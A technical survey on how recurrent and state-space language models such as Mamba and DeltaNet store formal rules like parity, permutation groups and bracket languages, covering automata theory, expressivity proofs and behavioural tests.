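# Mechanistic interpretability of recurrent and state-space language models: how they store formal rules

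## Recurrent models, formal rules, and what a match between them means

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a numerical memory, called the hidden state, from each token to the next. A token is a word or part of a word in ordinary language modelling, but in experiments on formal rules it is usually a single symbol, such as 0, 1 or a bracket. The hidden state is a vector or matrix whose size stays the same however long the sequence is. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, keep an entry for every past token and search those entries at each step, so their memory grows with the sequence.

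Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network produces its behaviour. Researchers try to work out what the network's internal numbers represent and what its weights compute from them. In a recurrent model, they mostly study the hidden state, because information from the distant past can affect a prediction only by passing through it.

Formal rules suit this work because, unlike English prose, they have exact specifications. One can also prove how much of the past a correct model must retain, which is a single bit for the rule "report whether the number of ones so far is odd". Researchers can therefore train a network on a rule and compare what they find inside it with what the rule requires. The architectures also matter in practice. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that layers of two recurrent designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, appear in recent large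 hybrid models, including systems from Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent.

### How the hidden state changes

One equation covers all of these models:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for the token at step t, h_{t-1} is the hidden state before the model reads that token, and F is a learned function that is the same at every step. A decoder function turns h_t into an output. Architectures differ mainly in how F uses h_{t-1}.

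The simplest classical version is the Elman network, or tanh RNN:

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)

Training sets the matrices W_h and W_x and the vector b. The function tanh takes a sum that includes the old state and squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The same token can therefore have a large effect on a hidden state whose coordinates are near 0 and almost none on one whose coordinates are already close to 1.

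The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of something passes through. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell state c_t and a hidden state h_t:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b), with h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The forget, input and output gates (f_t, i_t and o_t) depend on the current token and on h_{t-1}. A GRU carries one vector and blends the old state with a candidate for the new one. Its gates also depend on the old state.

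Mamba, DeltaNet and their relatives give up this dependence. Their update is affine:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t)

In an affine update, h_t = A h_{t-1} + b, where the matrix A and the vector b depend on the current token but not on the old state. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) classify an update as affine when its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to h_{t-1}, does not vary with h_{t-1}. By that test, the tanh RNN is state-dependent, as is any network whose gates depend on the old state.

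Affine updates make training faster. Applying two in a row gives A₂A₁h + A₂b₁ + b₂, which is also an affine update. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, without waiting for each hidden state in turn. Nonlinear updates do not merge in this way.

Mamba is the best-known state-space model, a family that borrows its equations from control theory. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start from a system that evolves in continuous time and convert it into steps of length Δ_t, which the model computes from the current token. For one coordinate of the state the update is

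h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

where A is a negative number fixed after training and B_t depends on the token. Since Δ_t is positive, the factor exp(Δ_t A) always lies between 0 and 1. The full transition matrix is diagonal: each coordinate has its own factor, and no coordinate feeds into another. A large Δ_t wipes the old state and lets the new token in; a small one preserves the old state and ignores the token. In the simplest case, Gu and Dao prove, the update reduces to

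h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t

with a gate g_t computed from x_t alone. (The proof uses the conversion rule that their paper describes; as Lahoti and colleagues point out, the released code uses the slightly different input term shown above.) This looks much like a GRU, except that a GRU's gate can respond to what the state already contains.

A Mamba layer also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the previous few before the recurrent update. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it as a local memory. The convolution complicates the search for stored rules because the layer can keep recent information in two places, the hidden state and the last few tokens inside the convolution. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3, a later version with a complex-valued state and a richer input term, can do without the convolution.

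DeltaNet stores a matrix S_t, which works as a table of associations between keys and values. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explain it, each token supplies a key k_t, a value v_t and a writing strength β_t. The layer looks up the value currently stored under k_t, removes it, and writes back a mixture of the old value and the new one. Written out, this is

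S_t = S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

If the key k_t has length one, the matrix I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ multiplies the component along the key by 1 − β_t and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. At β_t = 2 that factor is −1, so the matrix is a reflection. The original DeltaNet keeps β_t between 0 and 1, so its matrix can shrink the component along the key but never reflect it. Because the key can point in any direction and can change from token to token, a DeltaNet update can mix coordinates in a way that Mamba's cannot.

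"Affine" describes a single layer, given its input. In a stack, the second layer's input depends on the first layer's hidden state, so the stack can do things that none of its layers can do alone. "What the update equation allows" covers how far this helps and which rules each design can represent.

### Finite automata and equivalent histories

A finite automaton is the standard mathematical form for a rule with limited memory. It has a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and an output for each state. It processes a string by starting at q₀ and applying δ once per symbol.

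Parity is the smallest interesting case. Its automaton has two states, even and odd, and starts in even. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses this automaton as the target for its recurrent networks.

Many automata can implement the same rule. A parity automaton, for example, could wastefully count ones modulo 4 and output "odd" in two of its four states. Equivalent histories let us describe what a rule requires without referring to a particular automaton. Two histories (input prefixes) are equivalent if the rule gives the same outputs after both, whatever input follows. For parity, 1 and 0100 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of ones, but 1 and 11 are not.

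A rule can treat two histories the same at first but differently after more input. For example, the rule that accepts binary numbers divisible by three rejects both 1 and 10 (one and two). Appending a 1 to each gives 11 and 101 (three and five), and the rule accepts only 11. A model that had merged the two histories would correctly reject both 1 and 10, but would get either 11 or 101 wrong.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, ties this notion to automata. A finite automaton can carry out a rule if and only if equivalence sorts all histories into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states. Its states are the classes themselves, and the symbol x leads from the class of a history w to the class of wx. This minimal automaton depends only on the rule's input and output, so its states show which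 distinctions any correct model must preserve, however it stores them. A correct model may also preserve other distinctions.

Two further families of rules recur in the literature alongside parity. One is the composition of permutations. Objects A, B and C occupy three positions, each input symbol specifies which two positions to swap, and the task is to report the current arrangement. The six possible arrangements are the states, and together they form the group S3. Order matters, since swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. A running count is therefore enough for parity, where the order of the inputs is irrelevant, but counting how often each swap occurred is not enough for S3. With five objects the group is S5 and has 120 states. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through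 Negative Eigenvalues*, observe that many practical problems, such as following chess moves or evaluating code, are provably harder than S5. They use the term state tracking for the general task of determining a system's state from the sequence of updates applied to it.

The other family is Dyck languages, the strings of correctly balanced brackets. With one type of bracket, a model must track the current depth. The histories "(", "((", "(((" and so on all belong to different classes, because each needs a different number of closing brackets. There are infinitely many such classes, so by Myhill–Nerode no finite automaton can handle brackets of unlimited depth. If experimenters cap the depth at three, one bracket type needs five states, one for each depth from zero to three and one for strings that are already invalid. Two bracket types need 16 states, because the model must also remember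 which type of bracket it opened at each level.

### Every digital network is already an automaton

On real hardware, each number in a hidden state has a limited number of bits. A recurrent network whose hidden state has D numbers of k bits each can therefore be written as a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. Each possible setting of the bits is a state, and F is the transition function. If the hidden state instead holds real numbers, the automaton is infinite, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes.

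These state counts are far larger than the rules require. The network that van Rossem and Saxe trained on parity had 100 hidden units. At 32 bits per unit, it would have up to 2^3200 states, a number with 964 digits, while the parity rule needs only two. Finding that a network is a finite automaton is therefore uninformative. We need to know whether the large automaton contains the small one, that is, whether its hidden states fall into groups that behave like the states of the rule.

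The function that does the grouping is a state map: it takes a hidden state and returns a state of the rule. It may send many hidden states to the same place. What it must respect is the transition condition. Write m for the state map. For every hidden state h and every symbol x,

m(F(h, x)) = δ(m(h), x)

On the left side of the equation, the network updates before we read off the rule's state, while on the right we read off the state first and then apply the rule's transition. Grazzi and colleagues define a linear recurrent layer as implementing an automaton if this equation holds for every hidden state the layer can reach.

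However, a suitable map must exist for any network that gives the right output on every possible string. If two histories lead to the same hidden state, the network gives the same outputs after both, whatever follows. Since those outputs are always right, the histories are equivalent under the rule, and we can label the hidden state with their common class. The transition condition then holds on every state the network can reach. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved a similar result, that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton.

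Looking inside the network is still useful because nobody can test every string. A network with a separate hidden state for each of the 2,047 bit strings of up to ten symbols could pass every parity test up to that length and have no usable state for the eleventh symbol. Even where the grouping of hidden states is sure to exist, it can be clean or so scattered across the hidden space that its existence explains very little about how the network works, and parity provides examples of both.

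### Parity stored in one number

The cleanest version needs a hidden state of one real number. Chung and colleagues write it as

h_t = a(x_t) h_{t-1}, with h_0 = 1, a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1

This is an affine update with b = 0. A 0 leaves the number alone and a 1 flips its sign. The state map is m(1) = even and m(−1) = odd. On the string 1011 the two descriptions run side by side:

| Step | Symbol read | Hidden state h_t | State map m(h_t) | State of the rule |
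|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | even | even |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | odd | odd |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | even | even |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | odd | odd |

Step 3 illustrates the transition condition. The hidden state is −1 and the next symbol is 1. Updating first gives (−1)(−1) = 1, which the map sends to even. Mapping first gives odd, which the rule changes to even on reading a 1, so the two results agree. They also agree in the other three cases (hidden state −1 with symbol 0, and hidden state 1 with either symbol), so these four multiplications prove that the model is correct on strings of every length.

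The same rule can also be written in one-hot form, using a vector with one position per state that holds a 1 at the current state and 0 elsewhere. Even is then (1, 0), odd is (0, 1), and reading a 1 multiplies the vector by the matrix that swaps the two entries. A short lemma in *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (2026) shows that this works for any finite automaton if each symbol is given a matrix with a single 1 in each column, placed according to δ. An affine update with unrestricted matrices can therefore hold any finite rule, and the limits come from which matrices an architecture permits. Mamba, for example, cannot use a(1) = −1 because its factors lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second entry of parity's one-hot vector from the first gives h_t, the one-number form.

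A third solution, which Grazzi and colleagues discuss and reject, is a plain counter, h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, starting at 0. The hidden state is the number of ones so far, and the state map takes the remainder after division by 2. This too satisfies the transition condition exactly. But the count needs about log₂(t+1) bits after t steps, so it eventually exceeds any fixed precision, and the decoder has to learn a function that alternates between two values indefinitely. No single threshold on h_t separates even from odd, so an investigator using a linear classifier would miss parity even though the network computes it correctly while the count fits in the available bits.

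### Four conditions for a match

"The network has learned the rule" can thus mean several things, which call for different evidence. The claim splits into four conditions.

1. Output agreement: the model's outputs are the rule's outputs, including on strings longer than any in training.
2. Readability: a simple function of the hidden state returns the rule's current state.
3. The transition condition: updating and then reading gives the same state as reading and then applying the rule, at the hidden states the model visits and also at those nearby.
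4. Overwriting: replacing the stored state with another one makes the model continue as the rule would from the new state.

Output agreement is the easiest to check because it requires no access to the model's internals. Output agreement alone cannot distinguish between the sign-flipping solution, the counter, and a large table of memorised strings until the test strings are long enough for the counter or the table to fail.

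Whether a quantity is readable from the hidden state depends on which functions count as simple. If any function were allowed, it could compute the whole rule itself, and a researcher could wrongly credit the network with the result. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore fix the class of permitted functions in advance, most often linear ones. A classifier from this class, trained on the hidden state, is called a probe. They also check whether a function from the same class can read the quantity from the raw input. If it can, finding the quantity in the hidden state reveals little about what the network has learned. For example, depth in a valid string with one type of bracket is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. This is linear in the input, so a successful linear probe for depth is weak evidence. Parity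 is not linear in the input, so a successful linear probe for it is much better evidence.

Li and colleagues limit their criteria to representing the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. The transition condition covers those effects, treating the next symbol as the action. If a probe is right at every step of every tested string, the condition already holds along those strings, because the probe reads the correct state before and after each symbol. But the condition also applies to hidden states that the tested strings don't reach.

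The section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network), in an online text on neural networks and automata, defines a match between a network and a rule in terms of regions of the hidden space. Each state of the rule has its own region, and no two regions overlap. The network must start in the right region, every symbol must carry every point of a region into the correct next region, and the output must be right throughout each region. This is much stricter than requiring correct behaviour on strings, because finite strings reach only countably many points, while a region can contain uncountably many. A network that meets the definition follows the rule on strings of any length, even with small errors, provided that they do not push the hidden state out of its region. The text credits the idea to Casey's theorem, which shows that a network that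 computes robustly must have regions with non-empty interiors.

For the sign-flipping solution, the natural regions are the positive and negative numbers. A hidden state of 1.1 becomes −1.1 on reading a 1 and still maps to the right state. The error of 0.1 stays the same size, and further errors would add to it. Whether a trained network can do better depends on whether its update is affine, as discussed in "How a discrete state persists in a continuous vector, and how it drifts".

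The overwriting condition is needed because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output. For example, a network might store the parity as 1 or −1 in each of two coordinates, with a decoder that uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate would be perfect, but changing that coordinate would not affect the output. Deleting information is a poor substitute for replacing it, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows on Dyck strings. After the experimenters removed the direction that a probe had found, the model lost close to a third of its task accuracy, but the information remained, since a newly fitted probe read the state as well as before. Overwriting allows a more specific prediction. After the history 1, the sign-flipping model holds −1. If that value is changed to 1 and the next input is 1, the model should answer "odd" instead of "even".

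How much of the state an experiment overwrites also matters. The hidden states of all layers, together with any tokens held in short convolutions, determine everything a recurrent model will do next. Copying all of this from one run into another must make the second run continue like the first, whatever the internal code. The experiment is informative when it changes only the part of the hidden state that the state map reads. In a Mamba layer, the unchanged part includes a convolution that still holds the last few tokens of the old history.

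## What the update equation allows

An architecture's update equation limits which rules its hidden state can follow, whatever data the model trains on. Researchers prove that an architecture can follow a rule by constructing weights that implement it on strings of every length, and that it cannot by showing that every choice of weights fails on some string. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and some limit on numerical precision.

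*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the limit on precision matters. The hidden state is one real number. At step t, the model adds the current symbol's code multiplied by the square root of the t-th prime. These square roots never cancel one another, so the sum records which symbol came at which step. With unlimited precision and an unlimited decoder, a lookup table could use this sum to compute the output of any finite rule, but the sum would only record the input, and the table would apply the rule.

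### Why parity needs a negative factor

The one-number solution to parity multiplies the hidden state by −1 at every 1. To see why a positive factor cannot do the job, take a string that consists only of ones. The model then applies the same update at every step:

h_k = a h_{k-1} + b

If a lies between 0 and 1, the hidden state approaches b/(1 − a) in ever smaller steps. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and a starting state of 0, it takes the values 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. After 66 ones, consecutive states differ by less than 0.001. Eventually the hardware stores consecutive states as the same number, so no decoder can label one "odd" and the other "even". If a is 1, the state stays constant when b is 0 and otherwise changes by b at every step until it exceeds the available range. If a is −1, the state alternates between two values forever.

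Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved this limit for diagonal models with nonnegative factors, including Mamba. Their definition of finite precision restricts only the bits after the binary point, so the state could hold a running count of ones. But the normalization after the recurrence maps large counts to nearly equal values, and the layer's output converges as the string of ones grows.

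Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to matrices that are not diagonal. If all of a matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches particular directions) are nonnegative real numbers, the state after k ones again becomes constant at finite precision as k grows. In a stack, the first layer's output eventually stops changing, so the next layer receives a constant input and its output eventually stops changing too. The original DeltaNet has the same limitation because its eigenvalues, 1 and 1 − β_t, are never negative.

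Computing parity also requires the eigenvalue to depend on the input, because a 1 must flip the state and a 0 must leave it unchanged. State-space models before Mamba apply the same matrix to every token, and Sarrof and colleagues show that this also prevents them from computing parity, under a mild condition on the eigenvalues.

Grazzi and colleagues made a small repair, replacing each Mamba factor s with 2s − 1 and doubling DeltaNet's β_t, so that the eigenvalues range from −1 to 1. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested them on strings of 40 to 256, and scored the best of three runs on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On parity, Mamba's score rose from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000.

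Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative factors. When one symbol repeats, a layer with real eigenvalues settles into at most two alternating values, but counting modulo 3 requires three. Stacking layers helps only when the modulus is a power of two. For example, a second layer that receives an alternating input can double the period to four. Grazzi and colleagues prove that for every other modulus, some product of a layer's matrices must have a complex eigenvalue, which means that the product rotates part of the state. Products of real diagonal matrices, which Mamba uses, have only real eigenvalues. Accordingly, the modified Mamba reached only 0.241 on modular arithmetic, while the modified DeltaNet, whose matrices can mix coordinates, reached 0.971.

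### What gates between 0 and 1 can hold

Standard Mamba can still hold a large class of rules. Sarrof and colleagues proved that models with nonnegative diagonal factors handle exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages definable with concatenation, "and", "or" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. The set of strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on can be defined this way, as the strings that start with 0, end with 1, and never contain 00 or 11. A regular language is not star-free exactly when recognizing it requires counting modulo some number.

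The basic star-free device is the flip-flop, a memory that an input can overwrite or leave alone. Sarrof and colleagues build one for strings in which each bit follows an instruction to write, read or ignore, and the bit after "read" must repeat the last one written. The first layer stores the latest instruction. Its factor is 0 at an instruction, which erases the old value, and 1 at a bit. The second layer uses the stored instruction to set its own factor, which is 0 after "write", so that the new bit replaces the old one, and 1 otherwise, so that the old bit stays.

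A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes extends this to all star-free languages. It shows that any finite automaton can be broken into a cascade of simple parts, where each part sees the input and the states of the parts before it. Some parts permute their states and others are flip-flops. Star-free languages need only flip-flops, so a stack of Mamba layers can implement the cascade.

Sarrof and colleagues compared the theorem with trained models on 27 formal languages, 18 of them regular. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, Mamba learned all 11 star-free languages and kept perfect accuracy at lengths 51 to 100. It did poorly on the other seven regular languages.

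Nested brackets with a depth limit are also star-free, and a more compact construction handles them. The first layer counts depth, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. The second keeps one memory slot per depth for the type of bracket last opened there. After "([", slot 1 holds a round bracket and slot 2 a square one. Reading "]" lowers the count to 1, where the slot holds a round bracket, so ")" may come next. For K bracket types and maximum depth h, the model needs on the order of h log K coordinates, which is optimal up to a constant. Two-layer Mamba models, trained with eight bracket types, depth ten and lengths up to 700, were almost perfect at lengths from 700 to 1,400.

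This construction has no stack, so an investigator who searches only for pushing and popping could miss it. It doesn't have to clear slot 2 after the square bracket in "([]" closes, so that history and the equivalent history "(" can leave different hidden states. A correct state map therefore has to ignore every slot deeper than the current depth.

### The limits of diagonal updates

A diagonal model that uses complex numbers can count by rotation. Multiplying by a complex number of length one turns a point around the origin, so a turn of 120° per symbol counts modulo 3. Some rules are groups, meaning that every input can be undone. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at finite precision, one complex diagonal layer can track a group if and only if the group is commutative, meaning that the order of the inputs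 does not matter.

Diagonal matrices always commute, so the difficulty in the proof comes from the added term b. Each coordinate follows h → λh + b. If λ is shorter than 1 the coordinate forgets its past, and if λ is longer than 1 it blows up. If λ is exactly 1 and b is not zero, it drifts. The proof shows that one can freeze all such coordinates without harming the model. The remaining ones rotate about some centre. Now suppose that one input rotates a coordinate by λ about c₁ and another makes the opposite rotation about c₂. Together they give

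h → h + (λ* − 1)(c₁ − c₂)

where λ* is the rotation opposite to λ. This is a pure shift. Whenever two inputs have different centres, some input sequence repeats such a shift until the state leaves any finite range. All the centres must therefore coincide, and rotations about a single centre commute.

A model with k layers can track exactly those groups that can be decomposed into k commutative stages. S3, the group of arrangements of three objects, needs two. If s swaps the first two objects and r moves all three around in a cycle, every arrangement is zero or one s followed by zero, one or two r's. Layer 1 holds 1 or −1 and changes sign at every s. Layer 2 holds an angle, and each r turns it by 120°, forwards if layer 1 holds 1 and backwards if it holds −1.

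| Symbol read | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | State of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0° | start |
| r | 1 | 120° | r |
| s | −1 | 120° | s followed by two r's |
| r | −1 | 0° | s |

When the model reads s, the angle stays at 120° while the number of r's in the rule's state changes from one to two. The angle has meaning only together with the sign in layer 1, so a probe of layer 2 alone would misread the state.

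Mamba-3 has token-dependent rotations of this kind. Lahoti and colleagues recount that many earlier state-space models also had complex states, but Mamba dropped them because they did not help with language modelling. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) tests the effect of having a rotation separately from the effect of making it depend on the token. On counting modulo 3, Mamba-3 scored 95.26% on a scale where guessing gives about zero. A version with the same rotation at every token scored 0.85%, and one with no rotation scored 0.78%. On parity, the three scores were 100%, 4.05% and 3.03%. Rotations within a layer commute, so *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a token-dependent reflection, which improved tracking of S5 in a single block.

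### S5 and the class TC0

S5 cannot be broken down into commutative stages, because it contains A5, the group of even permutations of five objects (those made from an even number of swaps). A5 is not commutative and cannot be split into smaller stages. Therefore, no stack of diagonal layers with finite precision can compose S5 permutations on strings of every length.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) made an earlier argument, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, that allows more precision but relies on an unproved conjecture. They let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, which is enough for a counter. They then ask what kind of logic circuit could reproduce the model. Circuits in the class TC0 have the same depth for every input length and at most polynomially many gates. They can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which output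 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The class NC1 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

The proof starts by unrolling the recurrence from a zero state:

h_t = Σ_j (A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{j+1}) b_j

TC0 circuits can add many numbers at once, so only the matrix products could put a layer outside TC0. If all the matrices are equal, each product is a power of one fixed matrix. If they are diagonal, each product is a list of ordinary products, one per coordinate. TC0 circuits can compute both, so they can also compute a fixed stack of such layers.

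Composing S5 permutations, by contrast, is as hard as any problem in NC1, as Barrington proved in the 1980s. If Mamba could do it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but in December 2026 this is still a conjecture. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) calls whether such circuit classes are distinct a long-standing open question. The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson discusses in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), do not settle it, because they concern circuits that add and multiply numbers and show that such circuits cannot efficiently compute a quantity called the permanent.

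Merrill and colleagues also describe two changes, either of which allows one layer to recognize any regular language. One is to put a nonlinearity inside the recurrent update, as classical recurrent networks do. The other is to use an unrestricted matrix that depends on the token.

Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction on three groups with 60 elements each: A5, a non-commutative group that can be broken down into commutative parts, and addition modulo 60. A single layer of a classical RNN or of the unrestricted linear model was enough at every string length. On both non-commutative groups, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the strings grew. The circuit argument explains this only for A5, because the other non-commutative group lies within TC0. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the models were unable to express that group's rule or failed to learn it. The star-free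 theorem shows that Mamba at finite precision cannot express it, because tracking the group involves counting modulo 3 and modulo 5.

### Permutations as products of reflections

DeltaNet escapes these limits once β_t can reach 2, because its update can then swap two coordinates. For three objects, take the key k = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The update matrix is

I − 2kkᵀ =
[0 1 0]
[1 0 0]
[0 0 1]

This swaps the first two coordinates and leaves the third unchanged. Geometrically, it reflects the space across the plane where the first two coordinates are equal. Five different values can be arranged in five coordinates in 120 ways, so a five-number state can hold S5 without a separate coordinate for each arrangement.

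A permutation that moves m objects can be built from at most m − 1 swaps, so m − 1 reflections are enough to produce it. Grazzi and colleagues tested the simplest case by training on S5 with only swaps and "do nothing" as inputs. One DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully. With the original range, even five layers generalized only slightly beyond the training length.

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) allows more reflections per token. For each token, the layer produces n_h keys, values and writing strengths and applies the delta update n_h times. Its matrix is therefore a product of n_h factors of the form I − βkkᵀ, and one layer can compose permutations that each move up to n_h + 1 objects. The keys have to differ, since factors with the same key collapse into one. Computing time grows in proportion to n_h. If β is restricted to its original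 range, extra factors don't help, because any product of them other than the identity shrinks some direction, and permutations don't shrink any.

The same architecture can hold a rule in more than one way. Any permutation of four objects can be built from at most three swaps, and each swap is a reflection, so this method needs up to three reflections per token. But the 24 permutations also correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections, so two per token are enough. "Training experiments on how an automaton forms and what can hide it" covers which number trained models need. Another option is to add layers. Siems and colleagues prove that two layers with one reflection per token can track the symmetries of any regular polygon, including those of a triangle, which form the group S3. The first layer records whether the numbers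 of rotations and of flips so far are odd or even, and the second uses this to choose its reflection and decode its state.

### Sparse matrices for any finite automaton

Reflections can implement rules whose inputs permute the states. Many automata also have inputs that merge states, such as a reset. Grazzi and colleagues prove that products of reflection-like factors can implement these too, but the number of layers their construction needs may grow exponentially with the number of states.

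PD-SSM, a model by Terzić and colleagues, can represent any automaton with N states using only one layer and N coordinates. It multiplies a matrix P, with a single 1 in each column, by a complex diagonal matrix D. P alone supplies the one-hot code described earlier. Products of such matrices keep the same sparse form, so multiplying two of them takes about N operations, compared with about N³ for full matrices, and the model can still process a sequence in parallel. N coordinates is close to the minimum, because for every N, some N-state automaton needs at least N − 1 if each state has its own unique vector.

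PD-SSM trained on strings of up to 40 symbols scored 100% at lengths up to 256 on A5, and on S5 with four or eight different permutations as inputs. With 32 permutations on S5, it scored 1.07%. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) identifies a practical drawback, which is that producing the matrices takes memory proportional to N² for every token.

An investigator would look for different things depending on whether the model counts with P or D. A counter modulo 5 could use five coordinates, with P moving a 1 from one coordinate to the next at each count, or a single complex number that D rotates by 72° each time.

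### Logical and algebraic descriptions

*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) analyses these models with a logic for statements about the order of events. Its operators include "yesterday", meaning at the previous position, and "since". The statement "φ since ψ" is true if ψ held at some point and φ has held at every position after it. One coordinate can keep track of such a statement:

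h_t = ψ_t + (1 − ψ_t) φ_t h_{t−1}

Here φ_t and ψ_t are 1 when the statements hold at step t and 0 otherwise. The coordinate switches on when ψ holds, stays on while φ holds, and switches off otherwise. The factor on the old state is always 0 or 1, which is within Mamba's range if the endpoints are included. Nested statements need more layers. Logicians have long known that "yesterday", "since" and the Boolean operations together define exactly the star-free languages, which agrees with Sarrof and colleagues. Researchers can use this translation to label a coordinate with a sentence about the past and then check whether the coordinate's gate behaves accordingly.

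The algebraic approach treats each input string as a function on the hidden state. These functions form a monoid under composition. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) combines the monoids of successive layers through the wreath product, in which the action on one layer may depend on the state of another. The two-layer code for S3 is an example, since the sign in layer 1 determines which way layer 2 turns.

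Rounding makes the result of a long calculation depend on the order of the operations, so merging updates in pairs may not give quite the same state as applying them one by one. Merrill and colleagues assume that the difference is negligible. But *Complex KDA* (2026) points out that algebraic analyses have shown that rounding and evaluation order can change which rules a model can express. A proof about an idealized update therefore may not hold unchanged for the program that runs it.

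### What an interpreter can take from the proofs

If a standard Mamba model scores perfectly on parity up to length 40, that does not contradict the proofs, which concern unlimited length. The proofs do exclude a two-state code that works at every length, so an investigator should look for a mechanism that eventually fails, such as a table of short strings or a count whose values gradually become indistinguishable. Merrill and colleagues reported that the number of layers needed grew with sequence length only for the two non-commutative groups, even though Mamba cannot track addition modulo 60 indefinitely either.

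The constructions also provide specific mechanisms to test: a sign that flips, an angle that turns, a vector whose entries are shuffled, and a depth counter with one slot per level. Researchers can use each to predict where the state should be and what overwriting it should do. However, these mechanisms preserve the state indefinitely only if the factors that carry it forward have size exactly 1 (1, −1 or a pure rotation). In a trained model, small errors can build up (see "How a discrete state persists in a continuous vector, and how it drifts").

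A trained model does not have to use the construction from the proof. Sarrof and colleagues constructed their flip-flop with two layers, but a one-layer Mamba learned the task without error. They suspect that the short convolution takes the place of one layer. If so, an investigator who looked for the stored instruction in the recurrent state would not find it there.

Training may also fail to reach any working solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer complex diagonal models on S3, with strings of up to 60 symbols. Two layers are provably enough, yet none of the models passed 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond. When they started training close to the hand-built solution, a model learned the rule and stayed accurate on strings at least four times as long as those in training.

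## Behavioural tests of whether equivalent histories are treated alike

The proofs establish limits on which rules an architecture can hold, but only experiments can show whether a particular trained model holds one. The simplest experiments use only the model's outputs. Researchers often train a model to predict the next token in strings that obey a rule, then count how often its top prediction is legal. A model can get a nearly perfect score even if it has kept track of almost nothing about the earlier tokens.

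A model that treated bracket depths 2 and 4 as the same would pass any test of the next token after "((" and "((((", because an opening or a closing bracket may follow either prefix. Two closing brackets in a row are also legal after both. A third is legal only after "((((", so ")))" is the shortest continuation that separates the two histories. For depths 20 and 30, the shortest such continuation is 21 closing brackets.

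*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a column is a legal move until it fills up. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 stores nothing about the board, yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's next move is valid in more than 99% of states. The paper also proves that a model produces exactly the sequences the rule allows if its set of possible next tokens is correct after every legal prefix, but a model that is almost always right about the next token can still be far from having learned the rule.

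### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues test whether a model allows the same continuations after equivalent histories and, separately, whether it allows different continuations after non-equivalent ones. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

The compression test uses two prefixes that lead to the same state of the rule. The experimenters sample 30 continuations from the model after the first prefix and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. Because 30 samples can miss a disagreement, the measured score is an upper bound on the true score.

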